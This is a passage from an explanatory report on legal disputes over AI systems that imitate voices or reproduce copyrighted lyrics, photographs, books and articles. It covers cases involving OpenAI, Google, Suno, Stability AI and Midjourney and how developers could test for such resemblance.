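Altman also greeted the demonstration of the new voice features with a one-word post: "her".

The Washington Post checked OpenAI's account against documents, recordings and interviews. The Spokesman-Review also ran the story, as *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show*. The casting flier asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had warm, engaging voices, but didn't ask for anyone like Johansson. The agent of the actress who voiced Sky said OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. The reporters listened to brief recordings of the actress's first voice test, and her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

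This is good evidence that Sky is another woman's voice and that OpenAI recorded her before it approached Johansson. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI wanted. The company supplied the documents, and the agent spoke anonymously for a client whom OpenAI pays. A casting team can also favour a voice that sounds like a famous person's without noticing the resemblance.

Joanne Jang, who led work on the behaviour of OpenAI's models, said that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was the sole decision-maker on the voices. Altman was travelling during much of the casting. If Jang is right, Altman wanted Johansson for ChatGPT but didn't choose Sky. But OpenAI's interest in Johansson suggests that a voice like hers suited the product, and other people with the same product in mind might have liked a similar voice for similar reasons.

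Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that a jury would probably have to assess whether people could identify Sky as Johansson, and that Altman's post and the two approaches to her counted against OpenAI. The best evidence of likeness would be how many listeners thought of Johansson unprompted. Sky had been available for nearly eight months before Altman's post, but the reactions of people who listened after 13 May can't show this, because the post may already have put her name in their minds.

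Jang, who had spent countless hours listening to the actress who voiced Sky, said that Sky sounded nothing like Johansson, though the two shared some breathiness and huskiness. The actress wrote that people who know her well had never compared her to Johansson. Both statements may be sincere, but neither is strong evidence about resemblance, because someone who knows a voice well associates it with its owner, whereas most ChatGPT users had never met the actress and had seen plenty of Johansson's films.

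A blind panel could have caught the resemblance at any time between the recordings in July and the release in late September. By 11 September OpenAI also knew to check the voices against Johansson's, and it had about a week between her refusal and the release. A company that tries to hire a celebrity's voice and fails should compare its finished voices with that celebrity's before releasing them. This takes only one comparison per voice, so false matches are much less of a problem than in a large search.

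OpenAI's stated policy is that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice", which is close to the rule in *Midler v. Ford*. An accidental likeness doesn't break that policy, but OpenAI still paused Sky out of respect for Johansson's concerns, without any court ruling on the likeness.

### The podcast host in NotebookLM

In September 2024, Google added a feature to NotebookLM that turns a user's documents into a conversation between two synthetic podcast hosts, a man and a woman. Within weeks, a writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, said that the male host sounded "eerily like" David Greene, who had presented *Morning Edition* on the US public radio network NPR for nearly a decade. According to TheWrap, friends wrote to ask Greene whether he had licensed his voice to Google. He sued Google in a California state court on 23 January 2026.

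In *Complaint*, Greene (2026) alleges that Google trained its voice model on recordings of his programmes. He also alleges that Google deliberately made NotebookLM's host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used", so his claims don't depend on proving that Google trained on his recordings. Google denies copying him. A spokesperson said the voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*.

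Hiring an actor doesn't rule out imitation, since Ford's agency hired a singer to imitate Midler. Stronger evidence would be what Google told the actor, whether anyone mentioned Greene during casting, and whether engineers used other recordings to adjust the voice. A dated casting record like OpenAI's would help answer these questions.

Listeners disagree about whom the host resembles. Several people online have named Greene, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that others have suggested the former technology podcaster Leo Laporte or *Armchair Expert*, a comedy podcast hosted by Dax Shepard and Monica Padman. Greene cites a travel-technology site's review as one that compares the host to him, but the passage he quotes doesn't name him and compares the conversation to a "typical NPR explainer". So some listeners may have recognized a way of presenting that many American broadcasters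 share.

Some of the likeness could also come from the script. Greene has pointed to verbal tics that the host seems to share with him, and NotebookLM's scripts are full of filler words and casual phrasing. To test this, a tester could have a different synthetic voice read the same chatty script, and have the disputed voice read a plain text. If listeners name Greene when they hear the plain text, the voice itself resembles his. If they name him only when they hear the chatty script, whichever voice reads it, the resemblance comes from the script's conversational style.

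Before release, Google could have played both hosts' voices, along with unrelated voices, to a panel of radio and podcast listeners. Podcast and radio presenters were an obvious reference set because the product imitates a podcast. Monitoring would also have detected the resemblance, because the Poynter article appeared about 15 months before the lawsuit.

### What a confidence of 53–60% means

To support his claim, Greene consulted a company that searches the internet for deepfakes. It reported 53–60% confidence, on a scale from −100% to 100%, that Google had used his voice to train the software. The company considers anything above 50% relatively high.

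According to an exhibit to the complaint, four speaker-recognition networks compared Greene's recordings with the NotebookLM host and gave scores of 0.53, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.61. These are cosine similarities, so a score of 0.53 doesn't mean a 53% probability, but the company apparently reported them as percentages. That would explain the odd scale, since a cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1 but a probability can't be negative.

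The company also compared the host with four other men who present NPR programmes, to check whether the host sounded like NPR presenters in general. The highest score was 0.35. Greene scored 0.34 against one of these men, so two different people can score in that range. The host's scores with Greene are clearly higher, which is fair evidence that the two voices are alike.

Four men are too few to show how rare a false match is, though. Even if half of all male presenters scored above 0.5 against the host, there would be a 6% chance that none of the four did (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). They were also the wrong people to test, since nobody had said they sounded like the host. Laporte and Shepard would have been better choices, and the actor Google says it hired would have been the best.

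The company went further and gave its "confident opinion" that Google had trained on Greene's voice. To judge that step, compare how likely the score is under each explanation:

$$\frac{P(\text{trained on Greene}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{other explanation}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{P(\text{trained on Greene})}{P(\text{other explanation})}\times\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{trained on Greene})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{other explanation})}$$

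The left side gives the odds that Google trained on Greene after seeing the score, and the first fraction on the right gives the odds before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voice trained on Greene would score above 0.53 nine times in ten, and a voice based on a randomly chosen man would do so one time in a hundred. The last fraction is then 90, and even odds become 90 to 1. But Google says it used an actor, and people already thought the result sounded like Greene. If a voice based on an actor who sounds like Greene would score above 0.53 six times in ten, the last fraction is only 1.5, and even odds become 3 to 2, or a 60% chance that Google trained on Greene.

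So the same score can be strong evidence that two voices are alike but weak evidence of why. The evidence of cause is weaker still here because the company chose to test Greene after people had noticed a resemblance, and a man picked for sounding like the host will usually score higher than a man picked at random.

Greene's lawyers also filed recordings for the court to compare. They made the NotebookLM samples by uploading excerpts from Greene's podcast and having the AI hosts discuss them, so the topics match and the hosts may have repeated some of his phrases. Samples made from unrelated documents would have allowed a fairer comparison.

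### Which law covers an imitated voice

Greene brought four claims under California law. Two concern his right of publicity, one under a state statute and one under common law (law developed by judges in past cases). The others are for unfair competition and unjust enrichment. The difference between the two publicity claims matters if Google did use an actor. In *Midler*, the Ninth Circuit held that the same statute didn't help the singer because the voice in the commercial was Ula Hedwig's. Midler's common-law claim, which covers imitation, went ahead.

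On 2 March 2026 Google moved the case to federal court. In its notice, Google (2026) argued that all four claims were really about copying recordings. Federal copyright law overrides state claims of that kind, so a federal court would have to hear them.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), issued by Judge Charles Breyer on 23 July, rejected the argument that Greene's claims fell under copyright and sent the case back to state court. A state claim falls under copyright if it both concerns the kind of material that copyright covers and asserts rights equivalent to a copyright owner's. Breyer found that Greene's claims failed the first condition, so he didn't need to decide the second. The claims were "fundamentally about the program's outputs", a voice isn't something that copyright covers, and any copying of recordings was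 just a way for Google to carry out the alleged imitation.

He contrasted this with two older cases, one in which a singer complained about the use of a sample from her recording and one in which actors complained about the distribution of a film they had performed in. Copyright governed those complaints because they were about the recordings themselves. Google pointed out that a human did the imitating in *Midler*. Breyer answered that the ruling rests on the imitation of voices, whoever or whatever does it.

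Both sides were in an awkward position. Greene's complaint opens by accusing Google of training on "stolen copies" of his voice, but he had to argue that his claims weren't based on copying. Google denies taking his voice, but it had to argue that the case was about taking recordings. This wasn't an admission, because Google's argument concerned only what Greene had alleged.

Breyer's order decided which court would hear the case, not whether the voices are alike. The rules also favoured Greene, since Google had to prove the case belonged in federal court and any doubt counted against Google. Breyer noted that an unfair-competition claim about the copying itself would fall under copyright, so a plaintiff who complains mainly about training may not get the same result.

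Back in state court, Google filed a demurrer, a request to dismiss a complaint because it would fail in law even if every fact alleged in it were true. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported on 29 October that a judge had overruled the demurrer, so Greene can try to prove his case. Because the judge had to take the alleged facts as true, the ruling isn't a finding that Google imitated him or that listeners would mistake the host for him.

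### A cloned voice on TikTok

The Tokyo District Court has gone further than the California courts in stating a general rule, but its case involved deliberate imitation. *Your voice is not a genre* (Tokyo Ticker, 2026) describes how the anime voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda sued TikTok's operator to remove more than 180 videos that used an AI clone of his voice, posted by an account with over 200,000 followers.

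A user had posted the videos, so the case didn't concern a voice that TikTok or an AI developer had designed, and no one suggested that a model had come to sound like Tsuda by chance. Tsuda lost on 30 September 2026 because the account and videos were already gone, leaving the court nothing to order removed. The court didn't decide whether the videos had infringed his rights.

The Tokyo court did say that a voice represents a person's individuality much as a portrait does, and that using one without permission to profit from its commercial appeal can infringe publicity rights. Japan has no statute on publicity rights. Its Supreme Court recognized them in names and portraits in 2012, and the Tokyo ruling is reportedly the first to extend them to voices. In a report this summer, a Ministry of Justice study group also treated voices as covered. The broadcaster NHK reported in October that the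 economy ministry was considering naming voices explicitly in the unfair competition law.

The Tokyo rule depends on someone profiting from the appeal of a particular voice. A navigation app whose voice happened to sound like Tsuda's might not meet that condition if nobody chose the app for its voice. The case would be less clear if fans started recommending the app because of the likeness and the company kept the voice.

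Testing the TikTok videos would have been simple because Tsuda was a known target and his recordings are easy to find. TikTok could have compared each clip with those recordings and had people listen to the closest matches. Makers of voice-cloning tools have a harder job because, as the Japan Actors' Union has pointed out, a character's name alone can identify a voice actor. A tool that blocks requests for Tsuda by name may still imitate him when a user asks for one of his characters, which is the audio equivalent of an indirect prompt.

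### Musicians against Suno

Suno's music generator raises a different problem because its users can type in an artist's name. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that the musician Jason Isbell and several others have brought a proposed class action in federal court in Massachusetts. According to the Tokyo Ticker, they claim that typing an artist's name produces songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke that artist. They rely on the right of publicity in more than a dozen states.

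Suno responds that the prompt is the user's act, that its software replaces artists' names with descriptions of genres, that its training data has no field for artists' names, and that nobody owns a style. The first argument has some force, because a Suno user who types a singer's name wants that singer, whereas a NotebookLM user gets the male host without asking for anyone. The dispute therefore concerns likenesses that users intended, although Suno says it did not intend them.

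Replacing a name in a prompt with a description doesn't guarantee a different result. Image models still produced some characters when researchers made this substitution, which OpenAI's DALL·E 3 also makes. A detailed enough description of a singer's genre, voice and subjects could also lead back to that singer.

A tester could check whether the substitution works by generating 100 songs from an artist's name, 100 from the description that Suno substitutes for it, and 100 from a plain request for the same genre. Listeners would say whom each song reminds them of. If they name the artist for 30 songs in the first group, 28 in the second and 3 in the third, the substitution isn't working. Figures of 30, 4 and 3 would mean that it is. A separate group should read the descriptions and look at the cover art, because an audio test would miss any likeness there.

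The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint on 24 November 2026, adding 16 acts, including The Chicks and the estates of two artists. It also covers Suno's v6 model, which the plaintiffs say still imitates named artists. Suno says it trained v6 only on licensed music. If both are right, licensing the training music didn't prevent the imitation, just as training on openly licensed photographs didn't stop the CommonCanvas models from producing Mickey Mouse. A licence for a recording also doesn't necessarily permit imitating the singer, as Midler's case against Ford's agency showed.

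A day later the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the amended complaint", which had replaced the one Suno challenged. Suno can therefore move to dismiss the new complaint. The judge hasn't ruled on any of Suno's four arguments.

### Narrators and training

Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems or other voice technology, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). In early August both companies were asking federal judges to dismiss the cases.

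A narrator can make this complaint even if no product sounds like them, so tests for likeness would not help either side much. Cai and colleagues' test, which checks whose voices a developer trained on, is the relevant one, but it may not work on models trained on thousands of speakers. The companies' records would be better evidence.

The narrators may also face the argument that Google made unsuccessfully against Greene. If they object to the copying of their recordings rather than to a voice that imitates theirs, a court could decide that copyright law governs their claims. That would hurt narrators who don't own the copyright in their recordings, which publishers often hold.

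### Intention, training and recognition

Listeners' recognition of a person has had the most practical effect in these disputes so far. OpenAI withdrew Sky because Johansson objected to a likeness that many people heard, although the records support OpenAI's account of the casting. Greene's case is continuing because he alleges that ordinary listeners took the host for him. No court in these cases has said how many listeners must recognize a person, or how to count those who name somebody else, but a company can measure both numbers before release.

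Intention will probably matter more once a court has to decide who is liable. *Midler* concerned deliberate imitation, Greene alleges it, and Tsuda sued over clones. None of these cases has produced a ruling on whether a developer is liable for an accidental resemblance. *Greene* could, if he proves the likeness and Google proves that it cast an actor without thinking of him.

Intention is hard to prove from the outside, so small pieces of evidence can matter a lot. OpenAI had months of casting records in its favour, but a one-word post did much to undermine them. A company's position can also weaken after release. Even if Google shows that nobody had Greene in mind in September 2024, his lawyers can ask why the host kept the same voice after journalists had named him.

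Whether a developer trained on someone's recordings has mattered least in the disputes about likeness. Breyer treated such training as a possible means of imitation, and the public theory that OpenAI had trained Sky on Johansson was apparently wrong. Training data could still be evidence that a developer intended the resemblance. If engineers had used a folder of Greene's broadcasts to adjust the host's voice, that would be very damaging to Google. Finding his programmes among a million hours of radio would show much less, because they would be there whether or not anyone wanted the host to sound like him.

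## What have the disputes over copied works shown?

Lyrics, photographs and films can be copyrighted, unlike voices, so these lawsuits are mostly about copying. A model's output can be evidence that a product gave someone a copy of a work, and that the model itself contains one. Courts have disagreed about whether models contain copies, partly because plaintiffs have presented very different evidence.

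### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that represents composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its evidence was that ChatGPT supplied a song's lyrics or refrain when asked for them by title alone. On 11 November 2025 a Munich court granted most of what GEMA asked for, including an injunction and damages, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025).

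Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics but disagreed about whether the model contained copies. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. The prompts support that conclusion, since a title reveals almost nothing about the wording of a second verse. By Vijayavallabh's figure, a model trained without protected books gives a typical 50-token passage from them a probability of about $e^{-160}$, or less than one in $10^{69}$. Lyrics rhyme and repeat, so they are easier to guess, but not by enough to make coincidence plausible.

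The court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify specific data inside the model. Relying on computer science research about memorization, it held that a work is fixed in the weights if simple prompts can bring it out. This is close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which also depends on whether people can reconstruct the text, not on where the weights hold it. RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reports that the court found that both the stored lyrics and the chatbot's answers infringed copyright.

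OpenAI couldn't rely on the European Union's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer. According to IRIS, a newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges thought the exception so clearly inapplicable that they saw no need to ask the EU's Court of Justice. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, argues instead that memorization is an unintentional error in the later use of a model, so it could count as incidental to permitted mining. It adds that a plaintiff who says otherwise should bring economic evidence of unreasonable harm.

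Lack of intent is a weaker argument once the developer knows about the problem. Under German law, a copyright owner can also get an injunction against an unintentional infringement, although damages require at least negligence.

The court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. By GEMA's own account, then, some of the answers contained mistakes, and a test for exact matches might have missed those answers.

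The evidence covers nine songs that GEMA chose, so it doesn't show how many songs in GEMA's catalogue ChatGPT could recite. A developer could estimate this by asking for the lyrics of 1,000 songs by title, five times each, and comparing the answers with the originals. It would have to switch off web search first, because a chatbot that looks lyrics up can quote them without having memorized them.

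The ruling isn't final. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, listed an appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court in May 2026.

### Watermarks in London

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case that the photo agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty had already dropped most of its original case. It dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It dropped its claim about copied outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*.

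Getty's claim rested on specific prompts, so once those were blocked, Getty had little left to ask the court to stop. But blocking them didn't change the model's weights, and a reworded prompt might have produced the same pictures.

Getty still argued that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into Britain. British law forbids importing or dealing in an "article" that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), but she rejected the claim because Stable Diffusion's weights don't store copies of Getty's pictures.

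The research on Stable Diffusion partly supports her. Gokaslan and colleagues roughly estimate that the main network of Stable Diffusion 2 has room for about one in ten thousand of its training pictures, so a typical Getty photograph is probably not stored in it. But *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports recovering about a hundred near copies from an early version, including the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. The claim that the weights don't store copies is therefore not true of every picture, and a plaintiff who could extract its own photograph would have a better case than Getty's.

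That may explain why the London and Munich rulings seem to conflict. The Munich judges had the lyrics in front of them. By the end of the London trial, Getty had stopped asking the court to rule on copied photographs, and its main argument was the legal one that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The two courts also applied different statutes, so they might have ruled differently even on the same evidence.

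Getty had more success with its trade mark claim over watermarks. Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduced the watermark of Getty or its subsidiary iStock in its images, and the judge found that a handful of these images infringed Getty's trade marks. According to Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025), she found only one infringing example of Getty's own watermark. The law firm CMS describes the infringements as isolated and historical.

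Stock agency watermarks in generated images are a clear case of unintended resemblance, since hardly anyone who asks for a picture wants a watermark on it. They are also what one would expect from repetition in the training data. An agency puts the same mark on a huge number of different photographs, so the mark appears in the data far more often than any one picture. A watermark is therefore good evidence that the training data included marked photographs, but poor evidence that the scene underneath is a copy, because the model can draw the mark over a new picture.

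Developers could use a program that reads text in images to check each output for the names of the big stock agencies. The program would miss a badly garbled watermark, but a garbled watermark is also less likely to mislead a customer.

Justice Smith let Getty appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy but refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. She also added wording to her order to make clear that she had not ruled on the copyright claims Getty withdrew. The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in November 2026. Without the withdrawn claims, the appeal can't settle whether training on Getty's photographs in the UK, or producing copies of them there, would have infringed.

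### Two rulings without copied outputs

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on lawsuits by book authors against AI developers. Both developers relied on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. In both cases, the authors had little evidence that the models' outputs reproduced their books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of books they trained on. The plaintiffs didn't allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users. Alsup held that the training was fair use, but said the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed. He did not extend fair use to Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. That settlement, the largest sum in these disputes, arose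 from how the company got its books, a problem that testing the model would not have revealed.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria noted that Meta's Llama models hadn't produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books, even when tested with prompts designed to bring out training data.

Cooper and colleagues' measurements of whole books agree with that finding. The researchers could extract only 0.38% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* from Llama 3.1 70B, which would be about 300 words of an 80,000-word novel, scattered in short pieces. But they could extract about 91% of the first Harry Potter novel, so Chhabria's finding would have been badly wrong as a general statement about Llama, and J. K. Rowling could have brought him very different evidence.

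This also makes it hard for one author to represent others in a lawsuit. If a few writers sue on behalf of everyone whose books a company used, the model has probably memorized little of those writers' books, because it memorizes little of most books.

After Alsup's ruling, Ahmed and colleagues got nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel out of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed that Anthropic's filters didn't always work against a determined tester. The requests cost far more than the paperback, so this isn't evidence that ordinary readers were getting free novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is more worrying for a publisher, because it produced about three-quarters of the book for less than the paperback's price.

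Lost sales matter a great deal in a fair use case, so an extraction study is more useful to a court if it reports the cost of extracting the text as well as the amount extracted.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

In the cases above, any copied text or picture came from the model's weights. *Like Company v. Google* concerns text that a chatbot finds on the web while answering, so searching the weights would miss it.

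Like Company runs Hungarian websites, including one about Lake Balaton. In July 2023, that site reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarize the article, naming the website. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It also described critics' concerns about the dolphins and the environment.

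None of this was in the article. The pool's dimensions don't match its volume, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

The publisher Like Company sued in Budapest, and in April 2025 the Hungarian court sent four questions to the EU's Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The company based its claim on the right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

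On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the Court of Justice of the European Union, published his opinion. It doesn't bind the judges, who have begun their deliberations. The court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises his reasoning.

Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training isn't an online use of a press publication in any case. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had already called the case "factually murky", and Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had described the link between the facts and the question about training as spurious at best. If a model's answer gets an article wrong, that answer is poor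 evidence that the model memorized the article.

He gave his view on training anyway, while reserving the right to refine it in later cases. He thinks the text and data mining exception generally permits training. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, lists two limits: the developer must have lawful access to the material, which excludes pirate sites, and must respect owners who opt out in machine-readable form. This doesn't directly contradict the Munich ruling, because a rule that lets a developer copy texts to analyse them need not also cover a text that stays in the finished model.

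On the answers, Szpunar distinguished the news from the way a publisher tells it. Anyone may repeat the facts. A chatbot's use of an article can infringe the publisher's right to control copying in either of two situations:

- The chatbot got at the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall.
- The answer recognizably reuses the article's form of expression, so much so that the user no longer needs to read the original.

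A second right covers making the article available to the public. An answer service generally infringes this right if its answers systematically contain recognizable expression from the article, which implies that one such answer isn't enough.

Like Company's only example apparently fails this test, because the site had no paywall and the chatbot invented much of its answer. The invented parts may have harmed the publisher or Kozsó, but that is a separate complaint.

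Szpunar's test would be harder to apply than a search for matching words, since Rijo reports that paraphrasing an article doesn't by itself protect the chatbot. A developer would need to run two tests. First, it could collect 1,000 recent articles and the questions that users ask about them, and have people judge whether each answer tells the story the way the article does. Some resemblance is inevitable, because two reporters at the same press conference will write similar reports, so the judges should also compare each answer with another newspaper's article on the same event. Second, it could compare how many readers still open the article after seeing the answer with how many open it after seeing a bare list of facts. If 40% open it after the list and 5% after Gemini's answer, the answer is probably replacing the article.

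That second comparison has a flaw. Szpunar would allow a list of facts, but many readers want only the facts, so such a list also loses the publisher visits. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) describes publishers whose traffic has fallen as chatbot summaries replace lists of links. Szpunar's test would help them only where a summary takes their wording or structure as well as their news.

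### Ordinary prompts and contrived ones

When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, it attached about a hundred examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long passages of its articles. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results, had fed the model parts of the articles and had broken the terms of use. Its lawyers answered that the newspaper had only used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

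Both sides can be right, because the Times's examples show that the model can reproduce articles, while OpenAI's objection is about how often it does so in ordinary use. Suppose there were 20,000 attempts, a number in the range that OpenAI gave, and 100 of them worked. One success in 200 tries, with prompts designed to reproduce articles, would be enough to show that the articles were in the weights. But it would be almost no evidence of how often ChatGPT copies articles when people ask it for a summary of the news.

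Still, some of the newspaper's prompts were more natural. In one, a user complained that the paywall had shut them out of an article and asked for its first paragraph, then the next, as real people might well do.

Only OpenAI has the evidence about ordinary use, which is in its users' conversations. In November 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. OpenAI had objected that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would still leave 2,000.

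If one conversation in 100,000 contained a copied passage, a sample of that size would include about 200 such conversations. If the search found none, the 3/*n* rule would put the true rate below about 1.5 in 10 million, as long as the sample was random and the search could recognize the newspaper's text. The reference set is usually the weak point in an audit, but here it is almost complete because the Times can search against its own archive.

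Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. Their complaint includes pictures of Darth Vader, Yoda, Shrek and other characters that Midjourney generated when someone simply asked for them by name. Midjourney's defences include fair use and terms that tell users not to infringe. The studios allege that the company already blocks violence and nudity, so it could block their characters too. Hoag and colleagues' benchmark supports the claim that such blocking is possible, since some of the image models it tested refused about 80% of prompts that contained a protected name.

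Warner Bros. Discovery brought a similar lawsuit in September 2025. The company alleges that a request for a "classic comic book superhero battle" produced Superman, Batman and Wonder Woman, although the prompt is quite a natural one and named no characters.

The table compares the prompts in these cases.

| Case | What the prompt contained | Did the user ask for the work? |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | A song title | Yes |
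| *Like Company v. Google* | A website's name and a topic | Yes, for a summary |
| *The New York Times v. OpenAI* | In most examples, the opening of an article | Yes, in effect |
| *Disney v. Midjourney* | Mostly a character's name | Yes |
| *Warner Bros. Discovery v. Midjourney*, superhero example | A genre | No |

In every row but the last, the user wanted the protected material. Plaintiffs naturally look for their own property, so the courts have seen very little evidence about users who get a copy without asking for one and may publish it without knowing it is a copy. Getty's watermarks are the main exception.

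Whether a prompt was contrived also gets more attention than it deserves. The claim that a model contains a copy depends mainly on how much of the work the prompt supplied. GEMA's prompts supplied none of the lyrics, so the outputs are strong evidence. Outputs from a prompt that gives a detailed summary of each page are weaker evidence, as the dispute over Liu and colleagues' 85–90% figure shows. The claim that a product harms sales depends mainly on how many customers would write such a prompt.

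### Test records in court

A developer that tests its models before release has evidence that plaintiffs have struggled to obtain, and some of it could help the developer. A large random sample of real conversations with no copied passages would be the best evidence against the claim that copying is common. Dated records of tests and fixes would also matter if the Court of Justice follows Szpunar's opinion. He would hold a chatbot's provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider hasn't taken suitable measures that counter the problem credibly and effectively. According to Cornelißen, the opinion doesn't specify what those measures are. The obvious candidates are instructions not to quote, limits on the length of borrowed passages and a comparison of each answer with its source. A company could hardly show that any of these is effective without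 testing it.

A low average on the prefix test wouldn't show that a model hadn't memorized a particular book, and test outputs with no copied material wouldn't prove independent creation if the plaintiff's work was in the training data.

The same records could hurt the developer. In Britain, a company is liable for importing an infringing copy only if it knew or had reason to believe that the article was one. If the Court of Appeal decides that a model can be an infringing copy, a test report listing fifty novels the model can recite would directly prove that knowledge. In the United States, a court can normally award up to $30,000 in statutory damages for each infringed work, but up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For fifty novels, the maximum would rise from $1.5 million to $7.5 million. A memo showing that the company knew about the copies and released the model unchanged would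 help a plaintiff argue for the higher figure.

Plaintiffs in US lawsuits can usually demand a company's records of its tests for resemblance. A company may have its lawyers commission the tests, hoping the results will stay confidential as part of their legal advice. But if it wants to show a jury its good results, it will probably have to disclose the bad ones from the same programme.

Not testing for copies is a bad choice for most products, though a cautious lawyer might advise it. GEMA needed only song titles to find copies, and researchers have extracted books from four companies' commercial chatbots, so outsiders will find many of the copies anyway. A developer that hasn't tested would then learn about them from a legal complaint and have no evidence that it took care. The lawyer's advice makes more sense for a closed system that few outsiders can probe, but that is also where the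 developer's testing matters most to the people whose work the system contains.

A developer who does keep records should include failed attempts as well as successful ones. The dispute over the Times's examples stalled over the number of attempts, which can't be determined from the examples alone. The record should also include the exact model version, the sampling settings, the standing instructions and whether web search was on, since a court may examine the test years after the company has withdrawn the model.

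Once a company expects a lawsuit, US law requires it to keep relevant evidence, including records that might hurt its case. If it destroys documents on purpose, a judge can tell the jury to assume they were unfavorable to the company. The duty can also cover users' data. In May 2025, the court in the Times case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves.
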